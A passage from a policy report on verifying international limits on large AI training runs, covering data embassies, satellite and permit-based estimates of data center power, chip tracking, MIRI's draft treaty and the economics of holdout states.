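Insurers would also struggle to value a model. If it was only partly trained, the developer could show what it had spent on electricity and chip rental, but not what the model would have earned. If a rival obtained a copy, the loss would depend on whether the rival used it, which the developer might not be able to prove. Insurance is therefore much better suited to the building and the chips than to the weights.

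### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

A data embassy would give a data center some of the legal protection of a diplomatic mission. Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg for one in 2017 and has had it since 2019. According to EnterpriseAM, it stores copies of the Estonian state's most important databases at a data center in Luxembourg, and local officials need Estonia's permission to enter. If an invasion or cyberattack disabled the computers in Tallinn, the Estonian state would still have those records.

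Estonia's arrangement with Luxembourg directly addresses legal compulsion and seizure, but Estonia relies on it for much less than an AI developer would. The Luxembourg site holds backups, so Estonia would still have its records if Luxembourg broke the agreement. Luxembourg is also a fellow member of the EU and NATO, and has no evident use for Estonian government files. In a relocated training run, the original model weights would be at the foreign site, and the host might badly want them.

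An embassy's legal protection also belongs to a state, so a private developer would need its own government to claim the site and take responsibility for what happened there. The embassy would still get its electricity from the host's grid. Luxembourg couldn't lawfully enter, but a less friendly host could cut the power to a 230 MW site without entering it.

Few hosts may agree to such terms. Jesse Marks, who heads the advisory firm Rihla, told EnterpriseAM that it was "a big ask" to run sensitive work on another country's territory without letting that country see it. He expects states to start with simpler arrangements for emergencies. Yasir Atalan of the think tank CSIS thinks moving government data abroad will depend on reciprocity, which is easy between two states that back up each other's databases but harder when one side has all the AI companies.

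Saudi Arabia has considered going further, publishing a draft law in 2025 that would let some data centers, including ones that serve private customers, operate under a foreign state's law. This arrangement would complicate verification. If the host's officials can't enter a site, they can't take a monitoring coalition's inspectors in either, and the coalition would need approval from the developer's government. A disclosure rule could avoid this problem by applying to the power utility, which is outside the site.

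### Who would still take the risk

The risk of theft or seizure should discourage a private developer from moving a frontier run to a country it doesn't trust. The weights could be worth more than everything else at the site, today's encryption doesn't protect them from whoever controls the building, and the developer can't get them back after a theft.

These risks should discourage a developer even more if it is moving to escape an agreed limit. Such a developer could hardly ask a court or its own government for help if the host changed the terms, because it would have to explain what it was doing there. The host could also threaten to reveal the run. A country that keeps inspectors out and ignores its neighbors' agreements may also ignore its promises to the developer.

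The argument is much weaker for a developer backed by a state. Its government could negotiate directly with the host, send its own guards and technicians, and threaten consequences that no company could. It could also accept the loss of a cluster as part of a strategic program, as states do with failed satellites and canceled warships. If the two governments were close allies, the developer could give the host a copy of the model, so the host would have no need to steal it.

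Theft also matters less to developers that publish their weights, as Alibaba and DeepSeek have done with many models. RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. These developers would need to protect the weights only until release, though they would still care about their training methods and chips.

Companies in the reported cases have already accepted some of these risks. Tencent, for instance, presumably expected Japanese and Australian courts to uphold its contracts. The most worrying combination for verifiers is a state-backed developer and a holdout state that depends on the developer's government for loans, weapons or energy. A verifier with limited resources could start by listing those pairs.

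## Estimating a data center's capacity from satellite images and public records

A verifier watching countries whose governments share no power data can use satellite images and public records instead. These sources are good at showing whether a country has a large data center and fairly good at showing how much power the site could use, but poor at showing whether it is training a model now.

The research institute Epoch AI describes the most detailed public method in *Methodology*, the documentation for its database of AI data centers. The database started in November 2025 with 13 American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By late 2026, it covered 99 sites, whose computers could draw a total of 15.7 GW.

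### Finding candidate sites

Epoch's analysts usually start by searching company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, which often give only a city or county. They then look through satellite images of that area for freshly cleared land and large buildings. A New York Times report led them to Madison County, Mississippi, where they recognized Amazon's buildings because they had already studied an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data center in Ohio, they came across two others, belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

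Outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. The substation is usually outdoors in the United States but often indoors in China. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that substations may also be indoors in hot, dry countries such as the UAE. An analyst used to American sites could overlook these indoor substations.

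The Federation of American Scientists doubts that a large site could be found from images alone, because the buildings may be too generic, and it describes automated searches as mostly conceptual. Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about sites above 10 MW. They rely on a test by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier recognized every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. They say larger sites are easier to recognize because of their cooling equipment. A 10 MW AI site needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space but a large array of cooling towers, and only 3% of small and medium-sized American commercial buildings have any cooling tower. The cooling equipment at a 1 MW site looks like a hospital's or a hotel's.

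These two views conflict less than they seem to. Clymer's result shows how many data centers the classifier recognizes, but a search across a whole country also depends on how often it wrongly flags other buildings. If a country had 100,000 large buildings and the classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have a hundred false leads to check, which a government could manage. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend satellites as a first filter and admit that their 10 MW figure depends on a single analysis.

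A verifier usually has some hint to start from. Iran, for instance, located Stargate UAE after the project's backers announced its city and size. A commercial developer renting out 200 MW also has to tell potential customers that the site exists.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. In September 2026, Epoch's *AI data centers* put the share at 44%, with 86 sites. It has hardly changed since then, presumably because companies were building new capacity almost as fast as Epoch was adding it to the database. Part of the missing capacity is at sites that opened before 2024, which Epoch mostly leaves out on purpose. The rest includes many sites below 100 MW.

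Coverage is also uneven across countries. Most of the sites are in the United States, although Epoch accepts smaller ones abroad to improve the global balance and now covers two in the Malaysian state of Johor. The 45% figure is worldwide, so the share covered in any one host country could be much lower.

### Dating construction

Once analysts know where a site is, they can follow its construction through a series of images. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten meters wide, which is small enough to show cleared land and new roofs. The usual order of construction is clearing, foundations, steel frame, roof, outer walls, then cooling equipment and substations.

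The Federation of American Scientists used this sequence to check the claims of Khazna, a company building a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the UAE. On 15 October 2024, Khazna said construction had begun, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirms this. On 21 April 2025, it reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows that builders had not finished the foundations, and the visible steel was only nearing completion around August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It had also originally promised to start operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave a date of December 2026 for the first phase, more than a year later.

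Images taken during construction can also show what the roof later hides, such as where the rows of servers will go. Old images are easier to get than new ones, so a verifier who first hears of a site in 2027 could still buy 2026 images of its foundations.

### From cooling towers to megawatts

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove. The capacity of that equipment therefore gives a rough maximum for the site's power. Epoch built a statistical model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model uses a cooling unit's type, its floor area, and the number and size of its fans to estimate how much heat it can remove. Counting the fans requires satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less on the ground.

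An image of one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch's model estimates the towers' combined capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower.

Getting from there to a number of chips takes several assumptions:

- Google needs all seven towers at full load, so none is a spare.
- The cooling capacity is 1.1 times the power for the computers, because power supplies and lights also give off heat. Epoch applies a factor of this kind, which should lie between 1 and the site's PUE.
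- The PUE at full load is 1.2, Epoch's default for the largest cloud companies.
- The chips are Nvidia GB300s at 1.94 kW each. Google really uses its own chips there, so this step is hypothetical.
- Other computing equipment, presumably network switches and storage, adds 14%, as in Epoch's model.

The calculation is then:

- 210.5 MW ÷ 1.1 ≈ 191 MW for the computers
- 191 MW × 1.2 ≈ 230 MW at the site boundary
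- 1.94 kW × 1.14 ≈ 2.21 kW per chip
- 191 MW ÷ 2.21 kW ≈ 86,000 chips

The standard run in the first section also draws 230 MW, by coincidence. It had 100,000 chips because that section's calculation left out the extra 14% and used a slightly lower PUE.

According to Epoch, 80% of its estimates of computer power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Applied to the Omaha building, this gives the following range:

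| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for the computers | 136 MW | 191 MW | 267 MW |
| Power at the site boundary | 160 MW | 230 MW | 320 MW |
| Chips, if all are GB300s | 62,000 | 86,000 | 121,000 |
| Chips, if all are H100s | 100,000 | 139,000 | 195,000 |

This estimate would be enough to justify an inspection if an agreement limited each site to 20,000 GB300s, but if the limit were 100,000, the images couldn't show whether the building was over the limit.

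As with Malaysia's meter readings, the estimate depends heavily on the type of chip. Epoch AI compares sites in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would do the same amount of computing. Its *Google Omaha* estimates 199,000 H100-equivalents for the whole campus at 237 MW of computer power, or about 840 per megawatt. For a Chinese site with Huawei's chips, Epoch's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 81,000 at 170 MW, or about 480 per megawatt. Epoch expects the Omaha campus to use two thirds more power by 2028 but do four and a half times as much computing.

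### How accurate the estimates are

For Omaha there is a good check. A permit gives the towers' nominal water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which Epoch converts to heat with standard industry figures:

- 144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 cooling tower tons
- 48,160 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 MW

The model's estimate of 210.5 MW is within 1% of this figure. But the permit confirms only the cooling capacity, not how much of it Google needs or which chips are in the data center.

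In the one other case where Epoch knows the true cooling capacity, the model's estimate was also nearly perfect. For sites with some other reference, such as a known number of chips, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. These results slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch had adjusted the model using the same reference data. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's actual capacity could be double or half the model's estimate. The factor of 1.4 seems a reasonable compromise, but a verifier working in the Gulf should probably allow for a larger error, since cooling equipment is less effective in hot air.

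Mistaking one kind of cooling for another causes a much larger error. When Epoch's analysts first studied Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, they took its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW. They noticed the mistake because that was far too much for a building of that size, but a smaller error of the same kind might have gone unnoticed. The model doesn't cover some buildings, including those built to Amazon's standard design, because their cooling systems are hard to analyze from above.

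Analysts can also estimate capacity from a site's substations. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the local utility had published capacities of 8 and 150 MW for two substations. A third looked about as large as the 150 MW one, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could supply about the same, and the utility's announcements supported this. The cooling equipment gave a much wider range for the whole site, roughly 200 to 500 MW. The published capacity was 300 MW.

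Images can reveal power generation that the grid operator doesn't meter. In 2025, photographs from a chartered plane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center, although the company's permits covered only 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from that October shows 12. Such images could be useful in countries such as Malaysia, where the government wants data centers to generate more of their own electricity.

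### Permits, suppliers and trade records

Air quality permits, where they exist, are among the best checks. Backup diesel generators pollute, so American authorities usually require a permit that lists how many generators a site has and how much power each can produce. The generators' combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but at the largest AI sites it is increasingly common for it to be much lower. Epoch compared six sources for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Their estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

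Permits are harder to find abroad, and many governments don't put them online, but official notices can sometimes be found. In September 2026, a local government announced that one of Huawei's buildings at Horinger had passed a step toward completion. Epoch combined this with August images showing little construction activity and estimated that the building would be running by late December. Governments that want investors also publish a lot voluntarily. Kazakhstan, for example, has published the planned power of each data center in Ekibastuz, which a verifier could compare with the cooling equipment once it is installed.

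Baker and colleagues also suggest looking at suppliers, because data centers need many specialized components besides chips. A chiller manufacturer's records or a post on its website could reveal a data center, or confirm how much cooling equipment the operator bought for it.

Trade records are most useful for identifying the chips. Epoch usually infers the chip type from the site's owner and opening date, assuming that chips go into use about three months after they are sold. This works well for Google, which uses mostly its own chips, and less well for a rented building in Johor with an unknown tenant. Import records like those for Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary could show which chips are in such a building, if the descriptions of the goods are specific enough.

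A project's budget is another rough check on its capacity. Epoch's cost model comes to about $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power, the same as the Kazakh ministry's early estimate for Data Center Valley. If a government claimed to have built a gigawatt of AI data centers for $5 billion, either most of the chips would be missing or the claim would be wrong.

### Capacity and actual use

A site with cooling for 230 MW may draw less power than that. Some server racks may still be empty, and Epoch cites a report that about 76% of racks in the Horinger area are occupied. Customers may also leave chips idle. If our 230 MW site averaged 70% of its capacity, it would use about 350 GWh in ninety days instead of about 500, and its buildings would look the same in satellite images.

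Images do give some clues about whether a building is running at all. Satellites record different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves a colored smear in the picture. Epoch used such smears at Horinger, along with water vapor above the cooling towers and cars parked outside, to decide when each building had started:

| Date of the observation | Buildings running | Estimated power for the computers |
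|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | 1 | 42 MW |
| 12 May 2026 | 2 | 87 MW |
| 18 August 2026 | 3 | 170 MW |

These megawatt figures are still estimates of capacity. A turning fan shows that there is heat to remove, but the hall it cools could be half empty.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. Epoch's results suggest they were too pessimistic about estimating a site's maximum power, but they still seem to be right about actual consumption.

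Thermal images may help, because they show heat rather than reflected sunlight and also work at night. The British company SatVu sells thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) says that the company's HotSat-2 satellite photographed a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil. SatVu has an interest in promoting such stories, but the idea is sound. A data center is probably running if it is warm at night and probably idle if it stays cold for weeks.

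Estimating megawatts from the heat would be much harder. Wind and sunshine affect the reading, and cooling towers lose much of their heat by evaporating water, so they can look cooler than the data center's power use would suggest. Epoch sometimes uses thermal video from drones, which shows more detail, but a foreign verifier would need the host state's permission to fly one.

### How often satellites can look

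The Sentinel-2 satellites pass over most land about every five days, and commercial operators with sharper cameras advertise passes about daily or more often. The Federation of American Scientists considers this frequent enough that an image would always be available to buy if not for clouds, smoke or bad weather. The Gulf is much easier to watch than Malaysia because its skies are clearer.

Thermal images are harder to get. SatVu's HotSat-1 worked only from June to December 2023, according to ESA's *Announcement of Opportunity for HotSat-1*. HotSat-2 was launched in March 2026, but one satellite with many customers can't image every large data center each night. Space and Defense's *SatVu hires two executives after HotSat-2 launch* reports that SatVu planned to add a third satellite later that year and eventually have eight.

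In practice, the price of images limits analysts more than satellite orbits do. Images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At $300 per square kilometer, one image of the 26-square-kilometer campus site in Abu Dhabi would cost $7,800, and daily images for ninety days would cost about $700,000. That is a large expense for a nonprofit but a very small one for a government worried about a cluster worth $6.9 billion.

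Epoch's page on Horinger relies on only seven high-resolution images. Its published timeline has no observations between 11 June 2025 and 5 March 2026, a gap of almost nine months. A ninety-day training run could have started and finished in that time. Such gaps have little effect on capacity estimates, since buildings take years to construct, but they make it much harder to establish what a site was doing in a particular month.

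Night-light images are free and frequent, but they are too coarse for estimating a single data center's capacity. *Automated Extraction of Energy Systems Information from Remotely Sensed Data* (2022), a review of the field, reports that the main current source has pixels 375 to 750 meters wide. Khazna's 100,000-square-meter site in Ajman would fill less than one pixel.

### Is the site training a model?

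None of the images discussed so far is enough to answer this. For example, in December 2025 SatVu released a thermal image of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, that shows heat from the cooling systems and substations. Satellite Evolution Group's *SatVu releases first-of-its-kind thermal image revealing true operational activity* (2025) says it reveals activity in near real time. But the site belongs to a bitcoin mining company, and a hall full of AI chips could look much the same. The image was presumably also about two years old when it was released, since SatVu had no working satellite between the end of 2023 and March 2026.

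Satellite images would be far too infrequent to identify a large training run. The simulations mentioned in the first section needed at least two power readings a second to recognize one, or 172,800 a day, while a satellite might provide one or two pictures a day.

When Epoch AI knows what a site is for, it has usually learned this from people. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a 221 MW site in Inner Mongolia that, according to its operator, handles training-related work. Epoch thinks the chips there may belong to ByteDance, but isn't sure. Neither satellite images nor electricity records show who rents a building.

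*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that a data center involves many people, from AI researchers to the technicians who maintain the cooling, any of whom might talk. The proposed agreement would let international inspectors conduct interviews, mainly as spot checks on what governments report. Scher and Thiergart also propose offering whistleblowers asylum and holding interviews in neutral places. These measures could work quite well for a training run in a foreign country, since some of the staff will eventually go home.

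Outsiders may also discover the run from the finished model. Scher and Thiergart note that a developer has strong economic reasons to use a powerful model widely, and outsiders could then test it or observe its effects. Discovery would come too late to stop the run, and it might never happen if the developer used the model only for its own research or for cyber operations.

### Undeclared and underground sites

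The methods above work best for a commercial site whose owner isn't hiding it. According to the verification studies, they would work much less well against a state that conceals its data centers. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret sites, with a partial exception for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. If the chips were GB300s, 50,000 of them would draw about 115 MW.

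Koopmanschap and Barten use production figures to estimate how many AI chips could be hidden. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips made so far, researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owner, and much of the rest is probably traceable too. That leaves around a million unaccounted for, which is an upper limit on the size of the largest secret cluster, not an estimate of it. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites equivalent to 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

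Some proposed limits cover clusters far too small for a satellite to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters equivalent to 16 H100s. Such a cluster draws about 19 kW, less than many supermarkets.

Even a buried 200 MW site has to bring in power and release heat, and its builders first have to remove a lot of rock or sand. Older images of the excavation could therefore be more informative than new ones of the finished site. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only Scher and Thiergart's includes geophysical sensing, which measures signals such as ground vibrations. Koopmanschap and Barten didn't estimate how small a site such sensors could detect. The sensors would probably be more useful for examining one suspected site than for searching a whole country.

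Baker and colleagues propose combining satellite images with inspections of suspect sites. This is roughly how nuclear verification works. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has its own team of satellite image analysts.

Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz shows how different sources can be combined. An Iranian opposition group revealed the site in August 2002. That December, a Washington think tank published commercial satellite images of large underground halls under construction. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003 and saw the centrifuges. The images made the group's claim much more credible, but inspectors had to visit the site to establish what was inside.

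The IAEA asks states for the designs of their nuclear facilities and checks that the buildings match. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centers, so that nobody could add a hidden room full of chips. Inspectors would need to check a nuclear plant only occasionally, because changing its purpose usually means changing its equipment, but a data center can switch from serving customers to training a model in a few minutes with the same chips. The IAEA can also demand explanations because nearly every state has signed a safeguards agreement with it. A state that stayed out of an AI agreement would have made no such commitment, so a verifier with convincing images might still have no right to ask what they show.

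## Agreements that some states do not join

A state may refuse to join because it distrusts the inspectors or the countries that lead the agreement, or because it could make money by staying out. Once several large countries limit training runs, some developers will pay extra for a site where the limit doesn't apply.

Economists call it leakage when an activity moves from states that restrict it to states that don't. A carbon tax causes leakage if it drives a cement plant abroad, but the move cancels only part of the tax's benefit. Leakage could do more harm with AI training, because one large run in a state that hasn't joined the agreement could produce the model that the members wanted to prevent.

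### Why a coalition's share of capacity can mislead

If China, the EU and the United States formed a monitoring coalition, some data center capacity would remain outside it. Assuming round figures of 120 GW worldwide and 80% of it in those three places, the remainder would be 24 GW, enough for about a hundred training runs of 230 MW each.

Published counts of capacity vary a lot. Computer Weekly's *IDCA datacentres report* gives a world total of only 67.7 GW, with 43% in the United States and 69% in the top five countries. A coalition of those five would still leave 21 GW outside, which is close to the first figure.

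In *Energy demand from AI*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that China and the United States will account for nearly 80% of the growth in data center electricity use up to 2030, adding about 415 TWh a year between them. The rest of the world, including Europe, would therefore add roughly 110 TWh a year, an average load of more than 12 GW. The IEA expects demand in Southeast Asia to more than double.

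Most of the 24 GW would power ordinary servers. If a fifth of it went to AI chips, the high end of the estimate Scher and Thiergart cited in 2024, AI outside the coalition would have 4.8 GW. That is still about twenty times what one run needs, though it would be spread over many buildings and customers.

An agreement covering 80% of the world's data center capacity would still leave room for a large training run, because a developer looking for an unmonitored site needs only 0.2% of world capacity. The 80% share also describes where data centers are before an agreement starts, and it would fall if developers moved capacity to states that did not join.

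The coalition's share of capacity can also make the agreement look weaker than it is. A country full of small, old data centers adds gigawatts to the outside total but is of no use to a frontier developer. If Malaysia and the UAE both joined, the coalition's share would rise by only two or three percentage points, but developers would lose two of the most convenient destinations. A verifier would learn more from a list of sites outside the coalition that could soon supply 200 MW to AI chips.

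### When a developer would move

A company that wants to exceed the limit has a reason to move the run abroad if:

gain from the run > moving costs + (chance of detection × penalty)

The gain is how much more the run is worth to the company than the best run it could do within the limit. The penalty includes fines, lost customers and lost access to chips.

Several signals could expose the run. Suppose electricity data would do so with a chance of 0.7, chip records with 0.6, and satellite images and informants together with 0.5. These numbers, like the dollar figures below, are invented. If the signals are independent, the run stays hidden only when all of them miss it:

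- With electricity data: 1 − (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.94
- Without electricity data: 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.80

Even though the coalition has lost its best signal, the chance of detection falls by only 0.14. That can still change the decision. If the gain is $3 billion, moving costs $0.5 billion and the penalty is $3 billion, the company compares its gain with:

- 0.5 + (0.94 × 3) = $3.32 billion, so it stays
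- 0.5 + (0.80 × 3) = $2.9 billion, so it moves

The coalition could make up for the missing electricity data and deter the company again by raising the penalty slightly, to $3.2 billion.

But a holdout state may also protect the company from punishment. If the penalty fell to $1.5 billion, the company would move even if it was certain to be caught, because the move and the penalty together would cost only $2 billion. In this example, the reduced penalty matters far more than the loss of the electricity data.

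The assumption that the signals are independent is also generous. A government that withholds electricity data may also intimidate informants and falsify import records. If satellites and informants detected only runs that chip records would also have detected, the chance of detection would be 0.6 instead of 0.80. The rule also fits companies better than states, which may want a model for military reasons and care little about fines.

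### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction unless developers first learn to control it. Its researchers wrote one of the most detailed draft treaties, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium and used principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

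Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition and both would have to agree to its main decisions. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training, and monitor those above 10²². The draft estimates that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the higher threshold. For a ninety-day run, this means:

- 16 × 730 days = 11,680 chip-days
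- 11,680 ÷ 90 ≈ 130 H100s
- 130 × 1.2 kW ≈ 156 kW

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass the threshold in less than three hours. Electricity data could reveal that cluster but would be nearly useless for detecting one that draws 156 kW, so power-based verification could enforce only a much higher threshold.

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members wouldn't have to enforce the ban against non-members, but they would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce it. The draft also encourages members to gather intelligence on non-members but doesn't require it.

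Trade restrictions would be the main pressure on non-members. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them. Sales of other chips made with a 28-nanometer or more advanced process, including the processors in modern phones, would need authorization. If the coalition rarely granted it, non-members could lose access to much more than AI hardware.

Developers in a holdout state could still rent AI chips in a member state, where inspectors would monitor their use. This gives them a legal way to get computing power and makes relocation less attractive for anyone whose work is within the limits. The draft mentions a ban on such rentals as a possible further step.

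Under the draft agreement, if a state or company tried to build superintelligence, members would start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware, including in non-member states, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The member that acted would have to publish its reasons, and the coalition's two leading members would review the action.

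A state that has not joined would not have agreed to the agreement's terms and would presumably treat a strike on its territory as an act of war. The draft relies on the right to self-defense under the UN Charter, but many governments would dispute that a training run justifies a preemptive attack. The threat of strikes may also discourage the states that the coalition most wants to attract from joining.

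The draft makes leaving harder than most treaties do. Before leaving, a member would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Otherwise a state could join, buy chips freely, and quit once it had enough. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build weapons despite UN sanctions. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, also built them. That treaty probably still kept the number of nuclear powers low, but MIRI's researchers think even one superintelligence would be too many.

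They expect most countries to follow if the United States and China lead. They estimate that the next competitor would catch up in a couple of years if nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, and concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

### Why the draft tracks chips

Within 120 days, members would have to find every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, and bring it into a declared facility. They would update the inventory at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Monitors would track new chips from the factory to the building where they are installed.

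The best argument for using this approach with holdouts is that a coalition can monitor chip factories in its own members' territory and decide what leaves them, whereas a power meter is useful only if the host state lets someone read it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of the most advanced processors in AI chips at around 90%. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that these factories need, and two or three companies dominate the market for the chips' memory.

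Chip records also work for small sites. The draft's researchers think intelligence services could easily find a data center with 100,000 AI chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. If training methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a run that takes 100,000 H100s today would need only about 3,700 in three years. Those chips would draw only 4.4 MW before cooling, but a good register would still list them.

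Inspectors also need to know where chips are before they can check what the chips do. The researchers don't trust remote checks yet, partly because an owner could refuse to install the software the checks need.

Their plan still includes power consumption among the ways to locate existing chips, and power measurements among the ways to verify what declared sites are doing.

Taiwan's cooperation is essential but diplomatically awkward because China claims the island. According to the draft, Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States. A similar arrangement for chip factories would let Taiwan cooperate without formally joining an agreement.

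### Old stocks, smuggling and Chinese chips

Chips that are already in a holdout state when an agreement starts are the hardest to deal with. MIRI's researchers argue that these chips are worth tracking even if new production soon far exceeds the existing stock, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their proportion. This seems right, since 100,000 old chips can still train a model when the world has fifty million new ones.

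An inventory by members wouldn't cover chips in states that don't join. If Kazakhstan received the 45,000 chips in Firebird's license and then stayed out of an agreement, the coalition would know from export records roughly how many chips the country had, but couldn't make anyone declare them. The problem would shrink only slowly, since most of the chips would still work after three years.

Smuggling matters more if the limit is low. A run on 100,000 GB300s needs 1,389 of Nvidia's 72-chip systems, and moving that many past customs unnoticed would be a huge operation. The 130 H100s that could break MIRI's limit in ninety days would fit in 17 servers. Smugglers can almost certainly move that many, especially if they buy from a company in a member state with a strong incentive to look honest. If the coalition couldn't stop smuggling, the draft's fallback would be to end production of new AI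 chips, which would also hurt many harmless uses.

Chinese production is a serious objection only if China does not join the agreement. The draft acknowledges that China has an emerging supply chain of its own but assumes that Chinese factories would accept the same monitoring as other factories. A coalition of the United States and its allies could not monitor those factories. China could then sell AI chips to other states outside the agreement, and the coalition's registers would not include them.

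Electricity data would be most useful in that case, because a meter records the electricity used by Chinese chips as well as American ones. Huawei's chips may even be easier to notice, because they need about 75% more electricity than Google's for the same computing power, judging by Epoch AI's estimates for Horinger and Omaha. A run that draws 230 MW with Google's chips would therefore draw about 400 MW with Huawei's.

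### Why the last holdout is the most expensive

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), by the economist Scott Barrett, examines which treaties states would keep without a world government to force them. It defines a treaty as self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In Barrett's model, such treaties attract many members mainly when cooperation achieves little more than states would have achieved on their own. When cooperation would achieve much more, only a few states remain members.

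In Barrett's model, countries that stay out of an agreement still benefit from the cleaner air that its members pay for. A country that stayed out and hosted training runs would also earn income from hosting, and that income could rise as other host countries joined the agreement.

This example adds this rent to his approach, again with invented numbers. Ten states could join an agreement, and joining costs each state 1 unit. Every member restricts trade with outsiders, which costs each outsider 1 unit per member. Developers who want to avoid the agreement spend a total of 12 units on hosting, split equally among the states outside it.

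| Members so far | An outsider's gain from staying out | Its loss from trade restrictions | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 ÷ 8 + 1 = 2.5 | 2 | Stays out |
| 3 | 12 ÷ 7 + 1 ≈ 2.7 | 3 | Joins |
| 8 | 12 ÷ 2 + 1 = 7 | 8 | Joins |
| 9 | 12 ÷ 1 + 1 = 13 | 9 | Stays out |

An agreement that starts with three members grows to nine, but one that starts with two does not grow. The tenth state stays out because it then gets all the hosting business. To get it to join, the members would have to increase their trade restrictions by almost half or pay it a little over 4 units.

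In reality, one country might not have enough power and chips to serve every developer who wanted to leave, which would weaken its position. But the example suggests that a coalition shouldn't expect the last few hosts to join just because everyone else has.

### Tariffs and trade bans

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a club of countries that agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model, voluntary climate agreements collapsed, but a fairly small tariff could sustain a large club. The tariff worked less well as the carbon price rose, because staying out then saved more money.

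An AI agreement would probably have the same difficulty. A stricter limit on training makes an unmonitored site more valuable, so a higher tariff is needed to discourage countries from hosting one.

The effect of a tariff also depends on what the host sells. To use invented figures, suppose a country exports $20 billion of goods a year to the coalition and could earn $300 million from hosting. A 3% tariff would cost it up to $600 million, more than it could earn. Tariffs would work much less well on a Gulf state whose main export is oil, because coalition members need the oil and would pay part of the tariff through higher prices.

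The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best-known treaty to use such measures successfully. Members banned imports of the chemicals and some products containing them from non-members, and later banned exports of the chemicals to non-members. They exempted non-members that could show they were following the rules. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, starting in the early 1990s, money from a special fund. By 2009 every UN member state had joined.

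Combining penalties with incentives seems well suited to countries that want data centers. Kazakhstan and Malaysia mainly want investment and jobs, and a coalition could offer them licensed chips and monitored training runs. A country that stayed out would then have to give up this legal business to host unmonitored runs.

The parallel is weaker for exports. A refrigerator contains its cooling chemical, so a customs officer can check for it, but developers can send a model abroad as a file. The Protocol's members also considered banning products made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, and decided this wasn't feasible. A coalition that wanted to ban goods designed with an illegal model would have the same problem. Its trade restrictions would therefore work better on chips entering a holdout state than on products leaving it.

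The Montreal Protocol took effect only after states responsible for at least two thirds of global consumption of the chemicals it controlled had ratified it. A threshold based on share of consumption made sense because damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount released. A similar threshold would make less sense for an AI agreement if a single training run could cause the harm.

Even universal membership didn't stop all cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and a 2019 study traced much of the increase to eastern China. The scientists used air samples from other countries and needed no help from the factories or their government, but a training run leaves no similar trace in the air.

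### Certifying countries

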